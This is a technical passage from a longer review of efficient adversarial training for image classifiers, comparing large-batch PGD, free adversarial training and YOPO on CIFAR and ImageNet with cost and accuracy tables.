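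The robustness gained from these GPU-hours also differs between studies. Training at a radius of 16/255 is much harder than training at 2/255 or 4/255, the usual radii in later ImageNet work. The kind of attack matters even more. Kannan, Xie, Balaji and their colleagues all trained and tested with *targeted* attacks, which push the network towards one particular wrong class. Kannan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an untargeted attack can succeed by swapping two similar breeds of dog, which they don't consider a meaningful failure. But an attacker who only wants to cause an error has no reason to aim for a particular class. Wang and Zhang tested the ResNet-152 of Xie and colleagues with 100 attack steps at the full radius, and it scored 41.7% under a randomly targeted attack and 7.3% under an untargeted one.

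### Large batches and the learning rate

The attack steps must run in order, so extra GPUs help mainly by allowing a larger batch. With a 30-step attack and a batch size of 256, an ImageNet epoch takes 5,000 updates of 31 passes each, or 155,000 sequential passes. Increasing the batch size to 4,096 reduces this to about 9,700 sequential passes.

Larger batches have the drawback that the weights are updated fewer times per epoch. To compensate, Xie and colleagues and Balaji and colleagues followed a 2017 recipe for ordinary large-batch training, which raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Balaji and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for every 256 images in the batch, or 1.6 for a batch of 4,096. Such large updates can make training fail while the weights are still random, so training starts with a warm-up period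 at a lower rate.

In *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) later measured how much a large batch can reduce accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 for 30 epochs with a 4-step attack at a radius of 2/255, first on one machine with six GPUs and then on six such machines.

| Training | Batch | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
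|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 512 | 62.7% | 37.5% | 6,022 |
| Six machines | 3,072 | 57.1% | 31.0% | 1,932 |
| Six machines, layer-wise learning rates | 3,072 | 63.8% | 36.0% | 1,960 |

The larger batch lost about six points on both measures. Layer-wise learning rates recovered all of the clean accuracy and most of the robust accuracy. For the weights $\theta_i$ of layer $i$, the update is

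$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \,\tau(\|\theta_i\|)\, \frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_i$ is the optimiser's proposed change, and $\tau(\|\theta_i\|)$ is the overall size of the layer's weights, capped at 10. Dividing by $\|u_i\|$ removes the size of the proposed change and keeps only its direction. Each layer then moves by a distance proportional to its own weights, so a few layers with very large gradients no longer force a low learning rate on the whole network.

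The short schedule probably made the problem worse. Thirty epochs with a batch size of 3,072 give about 12,500 updates, compared with 34,000 in Xie and colleagues' runs.

### Communication between machines

When Zhang and colleagues trained on six times as many GPUs as one machine had, training was only 3.1 times as fast, so each epoch used almost twice as many GPU-hours. Computation was 5.7 times as fast, but exchanging gradients over a slow 1-gigabit network took 898 of the 1,960 seconds per epoch.

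A longer attack makes this delay a smaller share of training time, because the machines still exchange gradients only once per update. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the 30-step runs of Xie and colleagues. By the finer count, using 30 steps instead of four would have raised Zhang and colleagues' own computation to about 6,100 seconds per epoch and left communication at 898 seconds, for a speed-up of about 4.9. With one-step training, going from one machine to six cut the epoch only from 1,544 seconds to 1,109, of which 859 were communication.

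Fast links between GPUs remove most of the communication time. On a cluster that had them, communication took 15 seconds per epoch. Compressing the gradients from 32 to 8 bits per value worked less well. It cut communication to 592 seconds and barely changed robust accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy fell from 63.8% to 56.5%.

### Half-precision attacks and skipped weight gradients

Balaji and colleagues computed their training attacks in half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, and switched back to 32 bits for testing. Half precision halves the memory traffic for those numbers, and V100 cards have special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic.

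Rounding affects the attack less than the weight update because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value. A rounding error matters only if it flips the sign or turns a tiny value into zero, and such values contribute little to the loss. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass keeps small gradients from being rounded to zero and leaves every sign unchanged. Later work on one-step training measured the savings from mixed precision.

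Skipping the weight gradients during the attack saves more as the attack gets longer. With 30 steps, it reduces the computation per image by about a third, from the equivalent of 93 forward passes to 63. It can also prevent needless communication, because some distributed frameworks exchange weight gradients automatically whenever a backward pass produces them. Computing them during the attack could therefore trigger 31 exchanges per update instead of one.

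### Batch normalization with clean and attacked images

Kannan and colleagues trained on batches of both clean and attacked images to protect accuracy on clean images, while Xie and colleagues used only attacked ones. The choice mattered a great deal because of batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales each internal channel of the network using its mean and variance over the batch.

Clean and attacked images produce quite different means and variances, so when a batch contains both, the batch normalization layer computes statistics that fit neither kind well. Xie and Yuille tested the effect on ResNet-152 with the 30-step attack at a radius of 16. The network reached 20.9% accuracy under PGD-2000 when trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and 39.2% when trained on attacked images alone, which also took about 5% less computation.

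They then kept the clean images but gave clean and attacked images separate batch normalization layers, with all other weights shared. With the layers for attacked images, the network's accuracy was 38.3% under attack and 64.4% on clean images. With the layers for clean images, it reached about 79% on clean images, as good as ordinary training. But nobody knows at test time whether an image has been attacked, so the right layers can't be chosen for each image. Group normalization avoids this choice because it computes its statistics from each image separately. It gave 39.0% under PGD-2000 and 67.5% clean accuracy, the best combination of the three.

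Batch normalization uses the current batch's statistics in training and stored averages in testing. In adversarially trained networks, the two still differed at the end of training. Using the stored averages for the last ten epochs of training raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2% without extra computation.

The most useful result for people with limited compute is how these choices interact with the number of attack steps. The table shows accuracy under PGD-2000 and training compute, using the finer count for training on attacked images only.

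| Attack steps in training | Cost relative to ordinary training | Attacked images only | Mixed batches | Mixed batches, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 14.3 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 35.9% | about 0% | 31.2% |

Without clean images, reducing the steps from 30 to five cuts the computation almost fivefold and loses 3.3 points, so much of the computation in the 30-step runs brought little extra robustness, at least against targeted attacks. The same reduction destroys the network's robustness when batches mix clean and adversarial images. Kannan and colleagues used ten steps and mixed batches, so normalization probably explains part of their 3.9%, although they used a different network and shorter test attacks.

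Xie and Yuille found that deepening the network was a better use of extra computation. Increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points with adversarial training, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points with ordinary training.

### Two attack steps on eight GPUs

Wang and Zhang had already tried training with a much shorter attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the usual seven steps of size 2 scored 47.2% under PGD-100, and one trained with two steps of size 8 scored 46.2%. On ImageNet at a radius of 16, a single step led to severe label leaking, so they used two steps of size 8.

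Bilateral adversarial training changes the label as well as the image. The attack starts from a random point and pushes the image towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. The new label moves probability from the correct class to the others, giving more to those with lower predicted probabilities. On ImageNet, the correct class keeps at least 100 times the probability of any other class, but the other 999 together can still receive up to about 90%. Training without the changed labels worked very badly.

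Training ResNet-50 took about two days on a single machine with eight GPUs, about a fifteenth of the GPU-hours that Balaji and colleagues used for the same network. Under the finer count, the reduction in attack steps alone should lower the computation by a factor of 11 to 13, so the shorter attack accounts for most of the difference.

| Network | Clean | Untargeted PGD-10 | Untargeted PGD-100 | Targeted PGD-10 | Targeted PGD-100 |
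|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Wang and Zhang | 58.9% | 14.9% | 4.0% | 45.8% | 24.5% |
| ResNet-152, Wang and Zhang | 63.9% | 19.8% | 7.4% | 46.5% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-152, Xie and colleagues | 62.3% | 17.1% | 7.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

Under untargeted attacks, the two ResNet-152 networks perform about equally, with about 7% accuracy after 100 steps. Under targeted PGD-100 attacks, the 30-step network is 15 points more accurate. Wang and Zhang suggest that this is because Xie and colleagues trained on the same kind of targeted attack and used far more computation. The first reason seems more likely, because Xie and Yuille lost little robustness when they cut their training attack from 30 steps to five.

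### Short attacks in later work

Computing hardware has improved a great deal since 2019, but researchers still use fewer attack steps when they move to ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) went from ten steps to three, citing the need to reduce computation.

The number of steps still matters in their method, which trains up to three copies of a network side by side, one on clean images and two on different kinds of attack, and regularly averages their weights. By the finer count, the three copies together need 21 forward-pass units per image with three attack steps and 49 with ten. They chose a radius of 4/255, a quarter of what Xie and colleagues had used. At that radius, standard adversarial training of ResNet-50 scored 35.0% under AutoAttack, and the best version of their method scored 35.9%.

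## Free adversarial training (2019)

Each step of an attack normally requires its own forward and backward pass. Shafahi and colleagues computed the steps with almost no extra computation by reusing the backward passes that training already needs. They called the method free adversarial training, or Free-m, where m is the number of times in a row that the network trains on each batch. They used it to train a robust ImageNet network in about two days on four GPUs.

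### One backward pass for both gradients

PGD training computes the pixel gradients and the weight gradients in separate backward passes, but a single pass can give both. At every layer except the first, ordinary training already computes the gradients for both the layer's weights and its input. At the first layer, it skips the input gradient $W^\top g$ because there is no earlier layer to pass it to. That product is the pixel gradient, and computing it adds very little work in a deep network.

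The difficulty is that one backward pass gives only one attack step, and a second step on the same image needs a second pass. Shafahi and colleagues accepted the extra passes but made every one of them update the weights as well. The network therefore trains on the same batch m times in a row, which they call minibatch replay. The full algorithm is short:

1. Before training starts, set the perturbation $\delta$ to zero.
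2. Take a batch of images.
3. Add $\delta$ to the images, run forward to get the loss, and run backward all the way to the pixels. This gives the weight gradient $g_\theta$ and the pixel gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$.
4. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_\theta$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.
5. Update the perturbation: $\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\delta + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{\text{adv}}),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon)$.
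6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the network has trained on the batch m times.
7. Keep $\delta$ as it is, take the next batch, and go back to step 3.

To keep the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training, they divide the number of epochs by m.

### A run of 200 epochs with m = 8

Suppose ordinary training on CIFAR-10 takes 200 epochs with 128 images per batch. Each epoch has 391 batches, so the full run makes 78,200 weight updates. Free training with m = 8 passes over the data only 25 times but makes eight updates on each batch, so it also makes 78,200 updates. The table shows the work for a single image, and its last row uses the finer count from the first section.

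| Per image, over the whole run | Ordinary | PGD-7 | Free, m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 200 | 200 | 25 |
| Weight updates that use the image | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Attack steps | 0 | 1,400 | 200 |
| Forward-pass units | 600 | 3,400 | 600 |

The free run takes 200 attack steps, but the network trains on the results of only 175 of them with the image they were computed for. The eighth and last step on each batch comes after the final weight update for that batch, so its perturbation is applied to the next batch.

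### How the attack differs from PGD

Free training updates the weights between attack steps, whereas PGD keeps them fixed throughout the attack. Each change to the perturbation therefore uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and that update has just lowered the loss on the previous perturbation. A single update usually changes the network only slightly, so most of the gradient signs should still be correct, but the attack is weaker than PGD with the same number of steps.

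The network also trains on every intermediate perturbation, whereas PGD training uses only the final one. With m = 8, the eight updates on each batch use perturbations after zero to seven attack steps on those images. With m = 2, half of all updates use a perturbation not yet adjusted to the current images, and the other half use a one-step attack.

The steps are also coarse, each moving every pixel value by the full radius, compared with about a quarter of the radius in PGD-7. Since $\delta$ starts at zero, the algorithm can only change a pixel value by $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $+\varepsilon$.

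The oddest feature of free adversarial training is that it carries perturbations over from one batch to the next. A perturbation computed to make the network misclassify a photograph of a dog becomes the starting point for the image in the same position in the next batch, which may show a truck. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that the paper included no justification for this and no test of what happens without it.

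Later results suggest that the old perturbation helps mainly by giving the next attack a nonzero starting point. When Wong and colleagues used one-step training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 42.4% with each attack starting from the previous batch's perturbation, 44.0% from random noise and 0% from zero. In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) started every batch from random noise instead, and their free-trained networks were still robust.

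### Why large m lowers clean accuracy

Raising m gives each image a longer attack without increasing training time, but reduces the number of passes over the data. The network makes m updates in a row on the same batch, which can fit the weights to those images and undo some of what it learned earlier. Shafahi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the informative images of one class fall into the first few batches. The network would then see no useful example of that class for most of the epoch, and could forget it.

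"Adversarial Training for Free!" measured the effect of replay separately by training networks on clean images only, with different values of m. Accuracy changed little at small values but fell sharply at large ones. Even at m = 16, the CIFAR-10 network was more accurate on clean images than the PGD-7 network, which scored 87.25%. Replay alone, up to m = 16, therefore reduced accuracy by less than eight points.

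Free training with m = 10 lost 11 points of clean accuracy, so some of the loss must come from the adversarial examples themselves. PGD training causes a similar loss. On CIFAR-100, increasing the attack from two steps to seven lowered clean accuracy by eight points.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results

Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide residual network on both datasets at a radius of 8/255. The robust scores below are for PGD-100.

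| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 | 78.8% | 0.0% | 811 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.2% | 816 | 69.2% | 14.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 40.4% | 800 | 65.3% | 20.2% | 767 |
| Free, m = 6 | – | – | – | 64.9% | 23.2% | 791 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.2% | 785 | 62.1% | 25.6% | 780 |
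| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 45.8% | 785 | 59.3% | 24.9% | 776 |
| PGD-2 | – | – | – | 67.9% | 16.5% | 2,053 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.3% | 5,418 | 59.9% | 22.5% | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took a seventh of the time of PGD-7 training and produced a model about as robust, with clean accuracy just over one point lower. On CIFAR-100, it beat PGD-7 on both robustness and clean accuracy. Raising m from 8 to 10 did not improve robustness on either dataset and reduced clean accuracy further.

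The CIFAR-10 result changed little when the m = 8 run was repeated five times. Clean accuracy varied by about 0.1 points, and accuracy under PGD-20 with 20 random restarts was 46.5% ± 0.2 points. Under PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, the free network scored 46.6% and the PGD-7 network scored 46.5%.

Shafahi and colleagues also looked for signs that free training merely made gradients uninformative. They plotted the loss around a few test images and found that it was as smooth for the free network as for the PGD-7 network and rose fastest in the direction of the attack. However, all the attacks in these tests use gradients. AutoAttack did not yet exist, so the AutoAttack scores for free training come from later comparisons with one-step methods.

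They also compared free training with YOPO, a method from the same year that generalizes the idea by confining most attack steps to the first layer. For this comparison they trained a wider network with larger batches, and both methods reached 48.0% accuracy under PGD-20.

### ImageNet on four GPUs

For ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a single workstation with four P100 cards and 256 images per batch. Each run took around 50 hours, or about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about 7,600 for Kannan and colleagues on the same type of card. The comparison is loose, because the free runs used untargeted attacks at much smaller radii. At 2/255 the results were:

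| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.5% | 43.4% |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.6% | 42.0% | 41.9% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The same NeurIPS reviewer called this radius too small to show how robust the network is. Shafahi and colleagues also trained and tested at radii up to 7/255, and m = 4 gave the best robust accuracy overall. Wong and colleagues later tested free-trained networks with m = 4 against a stronger attack, PGD-50 with ten random restarts. The networks were 43.3% accurate at 2/255 and 31.1% at 4/255, so the original scores hold up well against PGD.

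The best m is lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR, probably because the schedule is shorter. The ImageNet runs with m = 4 lasted 92 epochs' worth of updates, which is 23 passes over the data. With m = 8, there are only 11 or 12 passes, and both clean and robust accuracy are lower. Another NeurIPS reviewer had pointed out this limit, noting that a larger m adds no computation only while it stays below the total number of epochs, and that training would probably go badly with very few passes.

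### Two-step PGD on ImageNet

The most informative ImageNet experiment compares free training with PGD-2 at a radius of 4/255, using the same network and otherwise identical settings.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, free, m = 4 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 3,016 |
| ResNet-50, PGD-2 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 10,435 |
| ResNet-101, free, m = 4 | 63.3% | 34.3% | about 5,100 |
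| ResNet-152, free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 36.0% | about 7,200 |

PGD-2 took about 3.5 times as long as free training, but was 4.5 points more robust and four points more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, free training was more robust than PGD-2. PGD-2 probably did better here partly because it made four times as many passes over the data, which seems to matter more when the schedule is short and the dataset is difficult.

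The time saved can also be used to train a larger network. A free-trained ResNet-152 nearly matched the PGD-2 ResNet-50 on robustness and slightly beat it on clean accuracy, in about 70% of the training time. (The times for the two larger networks are calculated from the ratios Shafahi and colleagues report, 1.7 and 2.4 times that of the free-trained ResNet-50.) However, a larger network also needs more computation each time it is used, so this approach makes sense mainly when training is the bottleneck.

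### How free the method is

Free training is "free" in the sense that it takes almost exactly as long as ordinary training with the same number of weight updates. This comparison favors free training because it assumes that ordinary training needs all those updates. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted about 200 epochs and 13 hours, at a time when entrants in speed competitions were training ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in minutes.

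Free training reduces the attack term in the first section's cost formula to nearly zero, but it makes the number of epochs much harder to cut. If a good ordinary schedule takes 30 epochs, free training with m = 8 and the same number of updates would make fewer than four passes through the training set. Wong and colleagues found that, with schedules designed for speed, free training took as long as PGD-7 to reach the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

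A long schedule also hurts PGD training, because the network starts to memorise its training images. To measure this effect, Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, for 200 epochs or the equivalent number of free updates, and compared robust accuracy on training and test images.

| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
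| PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
| Free, m = 2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 |
| Free, m = 4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| Free, m = 8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |
| Free, m = 10 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 |

Free training with m = 8 beats PGD-10 by 4.5 points here. However, the PGD-10 network had reached 47.1% a quarter of the way through training, and then got worse. Free training with m = 4 was at 35.4% at that stage.

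Counted in forward-pass units, PGD-10 stopped after 50 epochs takes 1,150 units per image, compared with 4,600 for the full run and 600 for free training. Free training therefore needs about half the computation of early-stopped PGD training to reach similar robustness, a far smaller saving than the sevenfold one in the original comparison.

### Simultaneous updates and the generalization gap

Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the smaller gap between training and test accuracy. PGD training finishes the perturbation before it updates the weights, while free training updates both at once. They analyse how much the trained network could change if a single training image were replaced. If it would change very little, the network can't have memorised much about individual images, and its test accuracy should be close to its training accuracy.

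For $T$ weight updates and $n$ training images, they derive these upper bounds on the gap:

$$\text{PGD: } O\!\left(\left(\tfrac{T}{n}\right)^{\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+1}}\right) \qquad \text{Free: } O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\,T^{\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_2+1}}\right)$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on the learning rate and the smoothness of the loss, and $\lambda_2$ also depends on the attack's step size. If the number of updates grows in proportion to the number of images, the bound for PGD stays constant, while the bound for free training shrinks towards zero.

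The theory is only weak evidence that simultaneous updates cause the smaller gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a higher upper bound for PGD doesn't prove that its actual gap is larger. Also, $\lambda_2$ can be large, in which case the bound for free training shrinks very slowly. A simpler explanation is that free training makes fewer passes over the data, so the network has less chance to memorise it. This may account for much of the difference, since in their experiments the PGD-10 network's gap was only 6.6 points a quarter of the way through training.

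Cheng and colleagues also found that free-trained networks were more robust than PGD-trained ones under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so the robustness doesn't come from uninformative gradients. They applied free training to TRADES as well, with m = 4. On CIFAR-10, this version scored 49.8%, compared with 50.4% for standard TRADES, and on CIFAR-100 both scored about 25%. A free TRADES update takes about 6 units per image by the finer count, compared with 27 for TRADES with a ten-step attack.

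### Later uses of gradient recycling

Other methods have also adopted the use of one backward pass for both the attack and the weight update, often called gradient recycling. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) applies it to AdvProp, which trains on adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images. It drops AdvProp's targeted attacks because reusing a gradient computed for a wrong label would train the network to predict that label. Training was also unstable at first. The loss became undefined when the attack used batch normalization's stored averages while the weight update used statistics from the current batch, probably because the shared gradient then came from two inconsistent versions of the network.

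SORA, a one-step method by Teymourian and colleagues, reuses the pixel gradient from the weight update by comparing it with the gradient that produced the attack. If the two point in different directions, the loss surface is curved, which is an early sign of catastrophic overfitting, so SORA shortens its attack steps.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes an interpretability method that also carries adversarial perturbations over between batches. It keeps one set of adversarial variables throughout training and updates it three times per batch. This saves computation, but training might trap the variables at values that no longer produce the worst case, so the final evaluation restarts them on every batch and takes more steps. The same precaution makes sense for free training, because a low training loss is weak evidence of robustness to a fresh attack.

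Researchers still use free training when they need many robust networks and can accept slightly less robustness. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used it to train 36 ImageNet networks, from small mobile models to a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, all with m = 4 and a radius of 2/255. The paper found that adversarially trained networks are a better source of transferred attacks than ordinary networks. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained networks reduced the accuracy of ordinary target networks to 26.6% on average, compared with 32.9% for attacks computed on ordinary networks.

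Their ResNet-50 scored 31.5% under PGD-20 at 2/255, about 12 points below the original free-trained ResNet-50 under a similar attack. Part of this gap may come from their attack step size, which was 0.6/255 instead of the full 2/255. If a pixel carries over a change of 2/255 in the wrong direction from the previous batch, three steps of 0.6/255 can't reverse it before the fourth and last update on the current batch. They also decided when to stop training their convolutional networks by the loss on clean images, which doesn't measure robustness.

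## Confining the attack to early layers (2019 to 2026)

*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced YOPO, which runs most attack steps through only the first layer of the network. It was published at almost the same time as free training, which instead saves computation by using each backward pass for two purposes. On CIFAR-10, YOPO gave about the same robustness as PGD-10 training in less than a fifth of the time.

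### The frozen gradient

Split the network into its first layer, $f_0$, and everything after it, $g$, so that the output for a perturbed image is $g(f_0(x+\delta))$. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attack needs is a product of two parts:

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_0(x+\delta)^\top p, \qquad p = \nabla_z L(g(z), y) \;\text{ at }\; z = f_0(x+\delta)$$

$J_0$ describes how each output of the first layer responds to each pixel, and $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing $p$ takes nearly all the arithmetic because it requires a forward and a backward pass through every later layer. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the first layer accounts for about 0.3% of the arithmetic in a forward pass.

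PGD recomputes $p$ at every step. YOPO computes it once and then reuses it for several steps. In YOPO-m-n, one batch goes as follows:

1. Start with an initial perturbation $\delta$.
2. Run the perturbed images forward and backward through the whole network. This gives $p$ and also the weight gradients, which go into a running total.
3. Hold $p$ fixed and update $\delta$ n times, using only the first layer.
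4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been m rounds.
5. Update the weights once, using the total.

If $\delta^{j,s}$ is the perturbation after $s$ cheap updates in round $j$, the updates are

$$\delta^{j,s+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta^{j,s} + \alpha\, J_0(x+\delta^{j,s})^\top p_j,\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big), \qquad \delta^{j+1,0} = \delta^{j,n}$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{j,n}),\, y\big)$$

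The weight formula uses the perturbation at the end of each round. The next full pass starts from the same perturbation, so one pass can serve both purposes. Taken literally, the formula requires an extra pass for the last round, but Zhang and colleagues count m passes per batch, and their training times fit that count.

YOPO-5-3 therefore makes 15 perturbation updates with 5 full passes, while PGD-10 makes 10 updates with 11 full passes. The gap is smaller by the finer count, 15 forward-pass units against 23, because YOPO computes weight gradients in every pass.

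### The optimal-control argument

Zhang and colleagues derived YOPO from optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a system that changes over time. They treat each layer as a time step and the network's internal representation of the image as the system's state. Adversarial training is then a game in which one player chooses the weights at every step to minimize the final loss, while the other chooses the perturbation, which is applied only to the starting state, to maximize it.

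A standard result called Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that the best choices must satisfy. It assigns each layer a function called a Hamiltonian. Without regularization, the first layer's is

$$H_0 = -p \cdot f_0(x+\delta)$$

The perturbation appears directly only in this Hamiltonian. At the optimum, the perturbation minimizes $H_0$ with $p$ held fixed, and this calculation involves only the first layer.

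The principle requires the value of $p$ at the optimum, which is unknown during training. Changing the perturbation changes the input to every later layer, which changes $p$. The principle shows that the first layer would be enough if the right $p$ were known, but it doesn't show that a $p$ computed at the start of the search remains accurate. It also assumes that layers are twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU, the usual activation function in image classifiers, because ReLU isn't differentiable at zero. The chain rule is enough to derive the algorithm, but whether freezing $p$ works has to be tested experimentally.

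### How long the gradient stays useful

Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, analysed the frozen $p$ as a source of error in the attack's gradient. They bound its error by a multiple of $\alpha(n-1)$, so it can grow with both the step size and the number of cheap updates. The attack's total error then has a bound of the form

$$A\, r^{\,mn+1} + B\,(n-1)^2, \qquad 0 < r < 1$$

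The left-hand term shrinks as the attack makes more updates in total. The right-hand term comes from the outdated $p$ and disappears when $n$ is 1. Increasing $m$ always lowers the bound, while increasing $n$ lowers it only up to a point.

Seidman and colleagues saw this pattern on MNIST when they trained networks for ten epochs with m set to 5 or 10. Robust accuracy fell quickly once n passed a certain value. The CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with it. YOPO-5-3 and YOPO-3-5 both make 15 updates per batch, but YOPO-5-3 refreshes $p$ more often, and its robust accuracy was five to seven points higher.

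The bound can't be used to choose n for a real network. The constant $B$ can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the proof again excludes ReLU. The proof also assumes that the loss curves downwards around a single worst perturbation, whereas one-step attacks work best when the loss is close to linear.

A further problem arises when the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear. $J_0$ is then the same for every perturbation, so with $p$ fixed, all n updates that recompute only the first layer move the perturbation in the same direction. They have the same effect as a single step n times as long, with clipping at the end. The standard versions of both networks that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 start with such a convolution. If they split the network directly after it, the attack in YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 was effectively a five-step attack with steps of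 6/255. Wang and Zhang had already found that two long steps gave nearly the same robustness as seven short ones, so longer steps may explain much of the benefit of the first-layer updates.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with an attack radius of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Under a PGD-40 attack, the network scored 96.3% after YOPO-5-10 training and 96.6% after PGD-40 training. YOPO-5-10 reached this level within 250 seconds, while PGD-40 training took more than 1,250. Training with shorter PGD attacks gave much lower scores, 77.0% for PGD-10 and 42.4% for PGD-5, which makes about as many full passes as YOPO-5-10.

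The experiments used CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a much larger wide residual network trained at a radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy in the table is measured against PGD-20, and the times are for the wide network.

| Training | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 robust | Wide clean | Wide robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 95.0% | 0.0% | 233 |
| PGD-3 | 88.2% | 32.5% | 90.1% | 39.2% | 1,134 |
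| PGD-5 | 86.6% | 37.8% | 89.7% | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 84.8% | 41.6% | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | – | – | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 82.1% | 38.2% | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 84.0% | 44.7% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was slightly more robust than PGD-10 on both networks and slightly less accurate on clean images. It also took about 30% less time than free training, with similar accuracy.

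### Why the time fell more than the passes

The wide network trained 5.7 times as fast with YOPO-5-3 as with PGD-10, although YOPO only halves the number of full passes per epoch. The rest of the saving comes from training for 40 epochs instead of 105, a 2.6-fold reduction. On average, an epoch took about 12 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and 26 with PGD-10, a 2.2-fold speedup.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the faster convergence to YOPO's use of every full pass in the weight update, whereas PGD discards the gradients from its intermediate perturbations. But YOPO's initial learning rate of 0.2, applied to the average of its m gradients, was also four times PGD's. Zhang and colleagues trained PGD for 105 epochs because this was common practice, and Wong and colleagues later trained robust networks with PGD-7 in far fewer. PGD training could therefore probably have achieved much of the 2.6-fold saving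 too.

The saving per epoch also depends on how efficiently the PGD code runs. Each extra attack step added about 220 to 230 minutes to the PGD runs, almost as much as the whole ordinary training run took. This suggests that the code computed weight gradients at every attack step and discarded them. Without that waste, YOPO-5-3 should be about 1.5 times as fast per epoch as PGD-10.

The experiment with TRADES avoids the difference in schedules, since all the runs lasted 105 epochs. It used the ResNet-18:

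| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ten attack steps | 86.1% | 44.5% | 633 |
| TRADES with YOPO-3-4 | 87.8% | 46.1% | 259 |
| TRADES with YOPO-2-5 | 88.2% | 42.5% | 218 |

YOPO-3-4 was 2.4 times as fast as ordinary TRADES and did better on both measures. This version trained only on the final perturbation, because adding up the gradients from intermediate ones did not help. The TRADES result is therefore better evidence for the early-layer attack than the 5.7-fold saving is, although it still lacks a comparison with a short attack that uses longer steps.

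### Free training as YOPO-m-1

When n is 1, YOPO recomputes $p$ for every perturbation update, so $J_0^\top p$ is the exact gradient with respect to the pixels. Each full pass gives one attack step and one set of weight gradients, as in free training. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe Free-m as essentially YOPO-m-1.

The main difference is that free training updates the weights after each of the m passes, while YOPO waits until the end of the batch. Zhang and colleagues delay the update because of momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths training. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if momentum builds up over several versions of the same images. YOPO also starts a new perturbation for each batch, whereas free training carries over the old one.

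### A less favourable test of YOPO

Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, later used YOPO-5-3 to train a different wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.8% with YOPO-5-3, 41.0% with free training and 48.7% with PGD-7. Training took 63, 119 and 383 minutes, respectively.

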